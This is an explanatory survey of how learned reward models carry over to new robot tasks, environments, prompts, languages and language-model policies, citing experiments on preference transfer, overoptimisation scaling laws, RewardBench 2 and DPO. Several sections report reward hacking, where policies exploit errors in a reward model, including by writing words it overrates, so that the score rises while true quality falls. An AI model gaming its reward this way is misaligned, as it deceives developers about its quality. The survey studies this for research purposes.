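There is no reason to expect a reward for one goal to serve an unrelated one. For example, a reward for closing a window is highest when the window is shut, so an agent trained on it will shut the window even if the person who owns it now wants fresh air. A more accurate reward or a better learning algorithm makes this more certain.

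Most tasks that people give one robot are not completely unrelated, though. Suppose the true rewards are as follows (the numbers are invented):

feeding = 10 × food swallowed − 5 × spills − 2 × force on the lips
drinking = 10 × water swallowed − 5 × spills − 2 × force on the lips

Two of the three terms are the same, so someone who has taught the robot about spills and force should only have to teach it about water. Even the terms that differ may depend on the same quantities, such as the distance between an object and the mouth, and a network could learn to compute those quantities just once.

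But comparisons of feeding clips contain no information about whether the patient is thirsty. The robot has to learn the new goal from new comparisons, a description, or hints in the new environment, all of which researchers have tried.

### A starting point learned from many tasks

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) reused the weights of a reward network as a starting point for further learning. They pretrained the network on ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles drawers, buttons, doors and other objects.

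Fitting one network to all the old comparisons at once would be awkward, because different tasks rank the same clip differently. Hejna and Sadigh instead used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for weights that are easy to adapt. Let ψ be the network's weights and Lᵢ(ψ) the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons for task i. One step of adaptation to that task gives

ψᵢ = ψ − α × (slope of Lᵢ at ψ)

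where α is the size of the step. MAML chooses ψ to make the sum of the losses Lᵢ(ψᵢ) small. It therefore judges the weights by how well they work after adaptation, and the starting weights need not be a good reward for any task.

On a new task, the program trains a policy from scratch and collects more comparisons of the policy's clips every few thousand steps. Each time, it resets the reward network to the pretrained weights and refits it to all the comparisons collected on the new task so far. A version that started from the same weights but kept updating them without resetting did worse.

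Hejna and Sadigh tested six tasks that were not among the ten. They allowed 200 comparisons for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. The agents succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks. PEBBLE, an earlier method that starts each task with an untrained reward network, could not learn a useful policy from so few comparisons and needed about 20 times as many to do as well.

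That saving doesn't count the comparisons used in pretraining. Each of the ten tasks had 25 variations with 6,000 comparisons each, or 1.5 million in total, all computed from the true rewards. Human raters could not realistically provide that many, so the method suits a laboratory that already has rewards or good policies for its earlier tasks.

In the tests with people, only one rater, who knew the benchmarks well, trained agents on four tasks with 36 to 100 comparisons each. PEBBLE could not learn to close the window from the rater's answers, but the pretrained reward helped by sending the arm towards the objects early on, which unexpectedly made the clips easier to tell apart. On the harder tasks, the rater also skipped fewer questions and made fewer mistakes.

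Experience from other tasks can also hinder learning. The pretrained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the door's handle before closing it, although slamming the arm into the door also works. PEBBLE, without this bias, made fair progress on the task.

Hejna and Sadigh also moved some policies from simulation to a real Franka arm. When the arm had to reach an unseen point, it stopped about 6 centimetres away on average, compared with 10 to 13 centimetres for PEBBLE. However, their threshold for success was 2.5 centimetres.

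All these new tasks resembled the old ones. In another test, a running robot had to keep to 1.5 metres per second after pretraining on ten other speeds between 0.25 and 2.75. About 100 comparisons were enough, but the new speed was in the middle of that range. For a task far from anything in the pretraining data, Hejna and Sadigh expect training a reward from scratch to work better than adapting one.

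### Moving the labels from one task to another

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) carries over the preference labels from the old task and fits a new reward to them. It looks for clips of the new task that play the same role as labelled clips of the old one, then gives them the same labels.

An arm near a button and an arm near a drawer are hard to compare directly, so PEARL compares the distances between clips within each task. Suppose the old task has two good clips 1 unit apart and two random clips 3 apart, with a distance of 5 between any good clip and any random one. In the new task, clips A and B are 1 apart, C and D are 3 apart, and the other distances are 5. Only matching A and B with the good clips, and C and D with the random ones, reproduces every distance. PEARL therefore labels A and B as better than C and D.

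In general, it looks for the matching T that minimises the sum of

(old distance between i and i′ − new distance between j and j′)² × T(i, j) × T(i′, j′)

over all pairs of old clips i and i′ and new clips j and j′. T(i, j) is the strength of the match between clips i and j, and the minimum is known as the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. The label for a new pair is an average of the old labels, weighted by how strongly the two pairs match and then rounded to a definite choice.

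In tests on eight pairs of Meta-World tasks, the old task supplied only four clips and the six comparisons among them. Between 68% and 87% of the labels copied to the new task were correct. To limit the damage from wrong labels, the reward model outputs an uncertainty along with each reward. Policies trained on these rewards still succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 92% when the labels came from the new task's true reward.

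The old task's contribution is less clear. When Liu and colleagues changed the old task from pressing a button to closing a tap, label accuracy fell from 78% to 72% for closing a door, but changed by about one point or less for the other three new tasks. Using 16 old clips instead of four made almost no difference. Two of the four old clips came from an expert policy and two from a random one, so the method may transfer little more than the difference between competent and random clips. That would be risky because, in the example, every copied label between the two groups would be wrong if C and D were the good clips and happened to vary more.

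The claim that the new task requires no labels also needs qualification, because the researchers collected the Meta-World clips for that task by running PEBBLE on it with 2,000 to 8,000 synthetic comparisons. The stored clips came from an agent that was already learning the new goal. The final policies trained only on this stored experience, without exploring for themselves.

Liu and colleagues found that labels were less accurate when tasks were less alike. Over ten pairs of tasks, the correlation between accuracy and one measure of the distance between tasks was −0.67. They also report that the method does poorly when tasks differ greatly, as they do in a set of simulated walking and running tasks.

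### Carrying over patterns in what people prefer

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that people want some of the same things in many tasks, such as a direct approach, little wasted movement and a steady grip. The method carries over a representation of clips, a reward model and the old labels.

The first stage uses only the old tasks. A network turns each clip into a vector, with a separate input layer for each task so that robots with different joints can share the remaining layers. For each labelled pair, the program subtracts one clip's vector from the other's to represent how the clips differ, for instance that one reaches the object sooner. A second network compresses these differences into a smaller space. Training keeps pairs with different labels apart in this space and makes the old tasks overlap, so that a pair's position depends less on which task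 it came from. A reward model learns from the clip vectors at the same time.

In the second stage, a policy practises the new task. The program takes pairs of its clips, places their differences in the compressed space, and matches them to the old pairs using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. The matched old pairs vote on each label, and the label gets a weight of

(winning share of the vote) × exp(−e/ē)

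where e is the error when the program compresses the new difference and reconstructs it, and ē is the average error for old pairs. With 80% of the vote and an average error, the weight is 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.29. If the error is twice the average, it falls to 0.11, so pairs unlike anything in the old tasks count for less. The reward model keeps learning from these labels while the policy trains.

People supplied 100 comparisons for each old task and none for the new one. Most experiments used two or three old tasks. On seven manipulation tasks and one walking task, the agents matched or beat agents given labels from the new task's true reward, and sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward itself. When the old and new tasks used different robots, performance fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points. PEARL did much worse in that test, but it was not designed to transfer between robots, and the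 team had to fill the missing inputs with zeros. Hejna and Sadigh's method did poorly throughout, even with 100 human comparisons on the new task, but it was pretrained on only a few hundred old comparisons instead of 1.5 million.

The team tested the system with parts removed. Matching raw clips instead of using the learned representation lowered performance most consistently. Without the old reward model, agents learned more slowly at first but caught up later in several tasks. The old reward therefore mainly sped up early learning, and the copied labels had more effect on the agent's final performance.

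The compressed space also suggests what information the labels carried. The direction from losing to winning clips followed progress towards the object most closely, then the directness of the path, and only weakly the smoothness of the movement. This information is useful for the arm because all of its tasks begin with reaching for something.

PrefO2O does not carry over knowledge of the goal. Suppose two people each have the same robot and a half-open window, but one wants the window open and the other wants it shut. Without comparisons from either person, PrefO2O would start from the same old labels and practice clips in both homes, so it could not reliably satisfy both. Benchmark tasks avoid this difficulty because a window that the robot has to close starts out open, so an agent that has learned to reach for objects and move them will often do the right thing. Wang and colleagues state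 that the tasks must belong to a related family, and that preferences about something no old task involved remain an open problem.

Policies from simulation were also tested on a real Kinova arm, with ten trials per task. The arm stacked a cube in seven trials and moved an object into a container in six. With PEARL, it stacked the cube in two trials and moved the object in one.

### Describing the new task in words

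ReCouPLe, the method that uses raters' reasons to prevent causal confusion, can take a new goal from a sentence. The score of a clip is

r(clip, task) = (vector for the clip) · (vector for the task description)

where the dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A fixed language model produces the second vector, so a new description immediately gives a new reward. The part that carries over is the network that turns clips into vectors.

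Raters' reasons help a learned reward transfer because the same reason can apply to different tasks. A rater might prefer a clip because the robot "lifts puck cleanly", whether or not a wall is in the way. The network can therefore learn about lifting in one task and use what it learned in another.

Hwang and colleagues trained the network on three Meta-World tasks: pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall. They held out a fourth task, picking up and placing the puck with no wall. The difference between the two pushing tasks should show what a wall changes, so subtracting it from the third task should give the fourth.

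A program generated 2,000 comparisons, each with a reason, for each training task. It split the true reward into parts, such as grip and distance to the goal, and calculated the preferred clip's lead on each. It then picked one part at random as the reason, with a probability proportional to the exponential of that lead. For example, if the preferred clip is ahead by 2 on grip and by 1 on distance, the reason is grip 73% of the time.

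On the task without a wall, the two versions of ReCouPLe ranked 66% and 63% of comparisons correctly, while a model trained without reasons scored 55% and guessing would score 50%. The test set had only 100 comparisons, so each figure is uncertain by about five points. The scores were also only about 65% on the picking task in the training set. Picking seems hard to judge in general, and moving to the new task reduced accuracy little or not at all.

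The team then used the reward to score stored runs of the new task and trained policies on them. These policies outperformed those trained on the other models' rewards, by up to a factor of two. Of the four methods, this one reuses the reward most directly, because the network's weights stayed fixed and only the description changed. But the new task was very close to an old one. It was the same task without the wall, and the two descriptions share most of their words.

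### What the tests demanded

The four methods faced tests of quite different difficulty.

| Work | What carries over | Closest old task | Comparisons on old tasks | Comparisons on the new task | How the new policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh | Starting weights for the reward | Same arm, other objects or speeds | 1.5 million synthetic for Meta-World | 200 to 2,500 synthetic, or 36 to 100 human | From scratch, while the reward adapted |
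| Liu and colleagues | Labels | Same arm, other objects | 6 synthetic | None for the reward, but 2,000 to 8,000 synthetic to collect the Meta-World clips | From stored runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Representation, reward and labels | Similar tasks, sometimes with another robot | 100 to 300 human | None | From scratch, while the reward adapted |
| Hwang and colleagues | Representation of clips | Same task with a wall | 6,000 synthetic, with reasons | None | From stored runs |

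Training from stored runs is an easier test for a reward, because the policy can't explore to find errors in the reward and exploit them. The policies trained from scratch did explore, but their rewards kept changing, so those experiments provide little evidence about whether a frozen reward would have been exploited.

Only Wang and colleagues used human labels for the old tasks in all their main experiments. But their raters had worked with similar robot tasks before, and the researchers measured success by the benchmark's own standard. Nobody tested whether the raters would have been happy with the new behaviour.

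### Varying the environment while people compare

When the environment changes and the goal stays the same, the true reward still applies. But other rewards also fit the comparisons, and varied environments make it easier to identify the true one.

Suppose a delivery robot's true reward is −a for each kilometre it travels and a further −b for each kilometre on grass. In one neighbourhood, every shortcut saves 1 kilometre and crosses 0.5 kilometres of grass, so the value of a shortcut is a − 0.5b. If raters choose the shortcut 57% of the time, that value is about 0.3 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Both a = 1, b = 1.4 and a = 2, b = 3.4 give this value, and more comparisons in the same neighbourhood cannot show which pair is correct.

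The difference between the two rewards matters in other environments. A shortcut that saves 1 kilometre and crosses 0.65 kilometres of grass has a value of 0.09 under the first reward and −0.21 under the second, so a robot using the first takes it and a robot using the second goes round. To find out which reward is right, we could show raters a shortcut with only 0.2 kilometres of grass. The first reward predicts that they choose it 67% of the time, and the second predicts 79%. Each environment gives a different equation for the reward to satisfy, and fewer rewards satisfy both equations than satisfy the first alone.

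CRED, which learns the weights of a few known features, looks for such environments automatically. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights. In each round it

1. draws possible weights from the distribution and keeps a varied handful,
2. plans the best route for each set of weights,
3. calculates which two routes would, when compared, reduce its uncertainty the most, and
4. repeats this in imagined versions of the environment, for example with gravel in place of some grass, and shows the rater the best pair it found.

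What carries over here is the reward itself, in the form of the weights.

Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, tested whether learned reward weights worked in new environments. Ten simulated users compared routes on a grid with brick, gravel, sand and grass. The researchers then used the learned weights to train policies on three maps not used in the learning. On average, these policies fell 0.7% short of the best possible reward, compared with 4.4% for the best competing method, which chose among random routes on the original map. In a second test on a street network, the shortfalls were 0.01% and 0.3%, respectively.

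The large gain came from combining varied environments with planning for several different weights. A new map is informative if the routes on it show where the candidate rewards disagree. When Tung and colleagues varied the environment but planned routes for the average of the possible weights, the shortfall on the grid fell from 6.3% to 4.8%, but on the street network it rose from 0.6% to 3.5%. Planning for several different weights on a single map did not help much either, with a shortfall of 4.5% on the grid.

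The 2026 paper *CRED* also compares choosing environments deliberately with picking them at random. Deliberate choice led to more accurate rewards in three simulated domains, although random routes in random street environments were competitive. But people found those routes harder to compare. In the study with 25 participants, CRED's rewards had a median correlation with the true reward of 0.97 for carrying a cup across a table and 0.78 for street navigation. With random routes and random environments, the figures were 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference on the table task was not statistically significant. The researchers had told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics. The study therefore shows that six answers can recover an assigned reward, but it didn't test how well they would recover a person's own preferences.

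These tasks were favourable to reuse because the designers supplied the right features and assumed that one set of weights holds everywhere. If the feeding robot's features had left out the force on the lips, varying the tables and spoons could not have made up for the omission. Most of the variation was also in layout and terrain. Only the simulated moon lander, which was tested in different winds, had actions whose effects changed between environments.

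### What demonstrations under several dynamics add

Variety matters even more for demonstrations than for comparisons, because a reward learned from an expert under one set of dynamics can, in the worst case, favour almost any behaviour under another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) gives a way to measure how much can be learned about the reward from each set of dynamics.

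If a small change to the reward, such as a slightly larger penalty for spills, would greatly alter the expert's behaviour, a few demonstrations are enough to detect it. Some changes, including potential shaping, would not alter the behaviour at all, so no number of demonstrations under the same dynamics can detect them. The undetectable changes are usually different under a second set of dynamics, so demonstrations under both leave the reward uncertain only in the ways that neither set can reveal.

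The program can also use this to choose the environment for the next demonstration. Suppose it has collected 100 units of information about the penalty for spills and 2 about the penalty for force. A demonstration in one environment would add 5 units about spills, a gain of 5/100 = 0.05, and a demonstration in another would add 1 unit about force, a gain of 1/2 = 0.5. The program chooses the second, though it provides less information in total. The same ratio helps to limit how badly the current reward could do in an environment. A large gain means that good behaviour there depends on something the program has little information about.

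Once the program has a rough estimate of the reward, the largest shortfall across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

CRED has no such guarantee, but comparisons can reveal trade-offs that an expert's behaviour never would, because an expert shows only good behaviour for the environment at hand. With comparisons, the program can show raters a route that no expert would take, such as a long detour over grass.

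Both lines of work rely on known features, with at most a few dozen weights in CRED's case, so neither shows that the approach would work for a neural network that learns from video. The reasoning also applies to such a network, but the approach protects only against changes in things the designers thought to vary. For example, comparisons with a dozen different spoons would not prepare the robot for a lower wheelchair.

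## Do reward models for language models carry over to new prompts, languages and policies?

Language model developers rely on reuse in every training run, while robot researchers test it in special experiments. Raters can't compare responses to every question a chatbot will get, so the reward model has to score responses to prompts that no rater saw. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several responses when a user asks a question (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). Many developers download a published reward model instead of training one. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models, about six years after researchers first fitted one to comparisons of text.

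These reward models have an advantage over those for robots and games because they start out as language models already trained on a lot of text.

### The learned score rises while quality falls

In 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that light training against a frozen reward model produced summaries that people preferred to the earlier ones. With heavier training, the reward model's score kept rising, but people liked the summaries less. This is called overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking.

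Measuring the whole curve with human raters would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against the smaller models, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n is a simpler method that draws n responses and keeps the one the smaller reward model scores highest, leaving the language model unchanged.

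Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α sets the early gain and β sets how fast overoptimisation eats into it. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values). The gold score then peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses, and its value there is 1. Choosing from 60,000 responses gives d = 3.2 and a gold score of only 0.66, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad response that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

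Larger reward models and more comparisons raised gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat guessing. The KL penalty acted only like early stopping. At a given divergence from the starting model, policies trained with the penalty scored no better on the gold measure than those trained without it, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also diverged much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

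*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. A quadratic formula in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula may not be essential.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons, M. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed roughly

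σ √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where K is the divergence allowed, σ is the spread of true rewards among responses, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The smaller of K and log(pM) sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy could safely move further, and if K is larger, the extra movement risks overoptimisation. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the two are equal at a divergence of 12.6. More data helps only slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by just 41%.

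The theoretical model assumes that each response's reward is independent of the others, so comparing some responses gives no information about the rest. Real reward models do generalise, but the gain still grew slowly with M in experiments. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 57.1% for a line in M. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for √(log M) specifically. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train policies.

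### New prompts and new subjects

The same experiment suggests that reward models can carry over to new prompts of a familiar kind. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the training set by adding prompts, from two up to 1,000, and tested the reward models on 128 others. Models trained on more prompts did better on these unseen ones.

New subjects are harder for reward models. In most of RewardBench 2, a reward model has to give its highest score to the one good response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same language model on two collections of comparisons, Tulu and Skywork. The results differed by subject in ways a single average score would hide. The best model trained on Tulu got 74% on factual accuracy and 71% on staying on topic, while the best one trained on Skywork got 63% and 94%. Training on both gave 73% and 89%.

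High scores on a familiar benchmark may also not carry over to new prompts. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, which uses mostly previously unpublished prompts, than on the original *RewardBench* (2024). Part of the drop comes from the format, because the original compares two responses, so guessing earns 50%. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original benchmark tended to produce worse policies.

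Malik and colleagues also measured how much unfamiliar prompts reduce the gains from policy training. They took a Tulu language model with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests and trained it on prompts from the Tulu collection. Its score rose to 60.4 with a reward model fitted to both the Tulu and Skywork collections, but to 57.0 and 58.5 with two reward models fitted only to Skywork. The mismatch in prompts therefore reduced the improvement by roughly a third to a half.

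Two papers from October 2026 suggest that new subjects remain difficult. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains a generative reward model (a language model that writes out its judgement) by combining specialists in three subjects. On ordinary chat, which was not one of the three, the model chose correctly 61.0% of the time, up from 59.4% before this training. On creative writing, it scored 5 points higher than a rival training method when choosing among several responses, but 3 points lower when choosing between two.

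*Divergent Paths* (2026) tests a scoring model separately on new language models and on new benchmarks. The scoring model predicts whether a language model working as an agent will succeed at a task. Its accuracy is the chance that it scores a successful run above a failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On runs by a language model not seen in training, accuracy was 0.795 after training on one other language model and 0.835 after training on two, close to the 0.86 for language models seen in training. On benchmarks not seen in training, the scoring model did no better than an untrained one, however much training data it had. This difference may not hold for reward models fitted to comparisons, because they predict human preferences rather than task success.

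### New languages

Reward models have carried over well to new languages. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained a reward model on human judgements in one language and used it to improve a language model's responses in another. They expected this to work because a good summary usually stays good in translation, and because their reward models started from multilingual language models.

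They tested summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and chatbot responses in English, Spanish and Russian. The chatbot reward models learned from comparisons, but the summary reward models from ratings of single summaries as good or bad. A judge compared the new responses with those of the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

With best-of-n, summaries had an average win rate of 58.8% across all 30 pairs of different languages, as judged by a large language model. Translating the training data and fitting a new reward model in the target language gave 57.5%. Human judges checked some of the pairs, and in the best cases they preferred the new responses more than 70% of the time.

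Sometimes a reward model from another language even worked better than one from the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns to overrate particular words. A Spanish policy can exploit a reward model that overrates some Spanish words, but it rarely writes the English words that an English reward model overrates. Word counts offer some weak support for this, since they alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another.

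The reward models did not have to be very accurate to be useful. On chatbot responses, they were sometimes less accurate than a rule based only on length. Their accuracy in a new language was also only weakly correlated with how much they improved the responses (Kendall's tau of 0.1).

All the languages in the study have plenty of text to learn from. The researchers expect less success on tasks where quality depends on culture. A good joke or letter of condolence, for example, may need different qualities in different languages, in which case the true reward would also differ between them.

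### A different policy

A reward model usually learns from responses by particular language models, and a different model may write different kinds of responses. Malik and colleagues tested this by training the same Tulu model separately with each of 17 reward models. The table shows five of them. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

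| Reward model built from | Comparisons used | RewardBench 2 score | Result with best-of-16 | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The reward models built from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and worked best for choosing among 16 responses. But when used as rewards for reinforcement learning, they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, while a much lower-scoring reward model built from Tulu improved it by 6.1. Both language models come from the same Llama base model. Rerunning the training with a weaker KL penalty did not remove the gap.

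These reward models could evidently judge the Tulu model's initial responses, since they chose well among 16 of them. They may have become less accurate as training changed the responses. By the formula above, best-of-16 has a divergence of only about 1.8, whereas reinforcement learning can move the model much further from its starting point. Malik and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built from, but did not show that this caused the gap.

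Malik and colleagues' benchmark was still useful for ruling out very bad reward models. One that they deliberately trained on reversed labels scored 6.1 on the benchmark and lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Above about 50, a reward model's benchmark score was a poor guide to the results of reinforcement learning. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than reuse the model itself.

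*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why a reward model can suit one policy and not another. Reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward among the responses a policy is likely to write. Suppose policy X usually gives one of two responses, equally often, which score 0.5 and −0.5, so the variance of its rewards is 0.25. Policy Y's two usual responses score 0.05 and −0.05 under the same reward model, so its variance is 0.0025. The reward model may rank both pairs correctly, but it gives Y much less guidance.

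Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. Other things being equal, this minimum time is 4.6 times as long for Y as for X. A policy can therefore improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with an inaccurate one.

To test this, they trained reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other language models. They also made a perfectly accurate but "flat" reward by shrinking the gaps between the gold reward's scores without changing how it ranks responses.

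| Reward | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Flat version of the gold reward | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The policy improved much more slowly with the flat reward than with less accurate ones. Across the seven rewards tested, the gain in gold reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and a negative correlation with accuracy. For the first couple of passes, some learned rewards worked better than the gold reward, but with longer training, the gold scores of policies trained on them levelled off sooner and could fall.

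Accuracy still matters, because variance only helps a policy increase the reward it is trained on, whether or not that reward is accurate. When the team trained several language models with four published reward models, using the one with the highest variance increased the score it assigned the most but did not produce the best gold score. The most effective reward model differed from one policy to another. Reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer can check for both problems with little effort by scoring a sample of the policy's own responses before training.

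### The reward inside a language model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the response's probability after training divided by its probability before training. With β = 0.1, a response that has become 20 times as likely has a reward of 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.3, and one that has become 20 times less likely has a reward of about −0.3. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a 65% probability that a rater prefers the first response. Training pushes the probabilities of the two responses further apart. Anyone who has the language models from before and after training can calculate this implicit reward for any response and use it to train or filter other models.

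Earlier work, including *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), found that implicit rewards do worse than explicit reward models on unfamiliar data. Razin, Lin and colleagues investigated the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025).

One suggested cause was that a model trained with DPO has to learn to write good responses, while an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. The researchers tested this with a puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The DPO model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. The DPO model could not produce a single correct route, so it did not need to learn to write solutions in order to judge them.

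Their explanation is that an implicit reward depends more on exact wording than an explicit one does. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the language model's internal representation of the response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. DPO, which learns an implicit reward, raises the probability of particular tokens. If it makes "I agree" more likely as an opening, it can make "Absolutely" less likely, even though both express agreement.

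In a small test, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agree with a statement, using four agreeing and four disagreeing responses. Both kinds then ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right 100% of the time, but the implicit ones only about 2%. That is far worse than guessing, so training had led the implicit models to rank disagreeing paraphrases above agreeing ones.

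Larger tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on general chat, explicit reward models were usually more accurate on ordinary unseen responses and on paraphrased or translated ones. On mathematics and code, implicit rewards did as well or better. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes weaker generalisation as a trade-off for DPO's simplicity, but these results suggest that the size of this disadvantage depends on how the new data differ from the training data.

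Someone who wants only the policy may lose very little by using DPO. In Malik and colleagues' tests, a Tulu model trained with DPO scored 60.3, and the best one trained with a separate reward model scored 60.7. An explicit reward model is safer for scoring text written by other language models, which will word things differently. It also gives good and bad responses scores that are further apart, which should help reinforcement learning.

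### New comparisons in repeated rounds

The usual remedy for overoptimisation is to repeat the whole cycle with comparisons of the current policy's responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds. In each round, a gold reward model compared two responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The policy was small, with 410 million parameters, and so were the learned reward models, with 70 to 160 million.

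After one round, heavy training drove the gold score below zero. With reward models from later rounds, the score stayed positive even at high divergence when each policy started afresh. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

Keeping all the old comparisons worked best. This fits McKinney and colleagues' suggestion that a reward model needs examples of poor behaviour as well as good, but the amount of data seems to have mattered more than the mixture. By the fourth round, the full collection held 4,000 comparisons. Wolf and colleagues found that a mixed sample of 1,000 from all four rounds worked only slightly better than the newest 1,000. Averaging the reward models from different rounds gave no clear benefit with the smallest models, although it helped more with larger ones.

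Restarting the policy from the original model in every round also gave the best results. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover from earlier overoptimisation. In one version, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Restarting the policy is a mild form of relearning, since the fresh policy trains on a reward model fitted largely to the responses of earlier policies. It succeeded here, whereas frozen rewards failed in several Atari games. But the fresh policy could already write, and it was the same model that had produced the first round of responses, so the reward model's training data already included responses from the policy's starting point.

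### Beside rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers don't need a learned reward because a program can check the answer. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, run tests on computer code or execute a database query. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives these as examples of checkers that keep working in new domains. The rule for correctness stays the same on new problems, so a developer can measure how well a policy does on them by running the checker on a sample. The average score from a learned reward model is not as dependable a measure, because the reward model may be wrong about the new problems.

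Automatic checks, like learned rewards, are more useful for training some policies than others. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the policy succeeds with probability q, the reward variance is q(1 − q). This is 0.25 for a policy that succeeds half the time, but about 0.01 for one that succeeds 1% of the time. Razin and colleagues' argument implies that the second policy will learn slowly even though the checker is never wrong.

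Programs that check answers have not replaced learned preferences. Aouad and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still describe learning a model of users' preferences, either explicitly or through a method like DPO, as a typical part of training a language model after its initial training on text. No program can check whether advice is tactful or a story is worth reading. When a developer applies a learned reward to a new kind of advice or story, the only direct way to test whether the reward still works is to ask people again.
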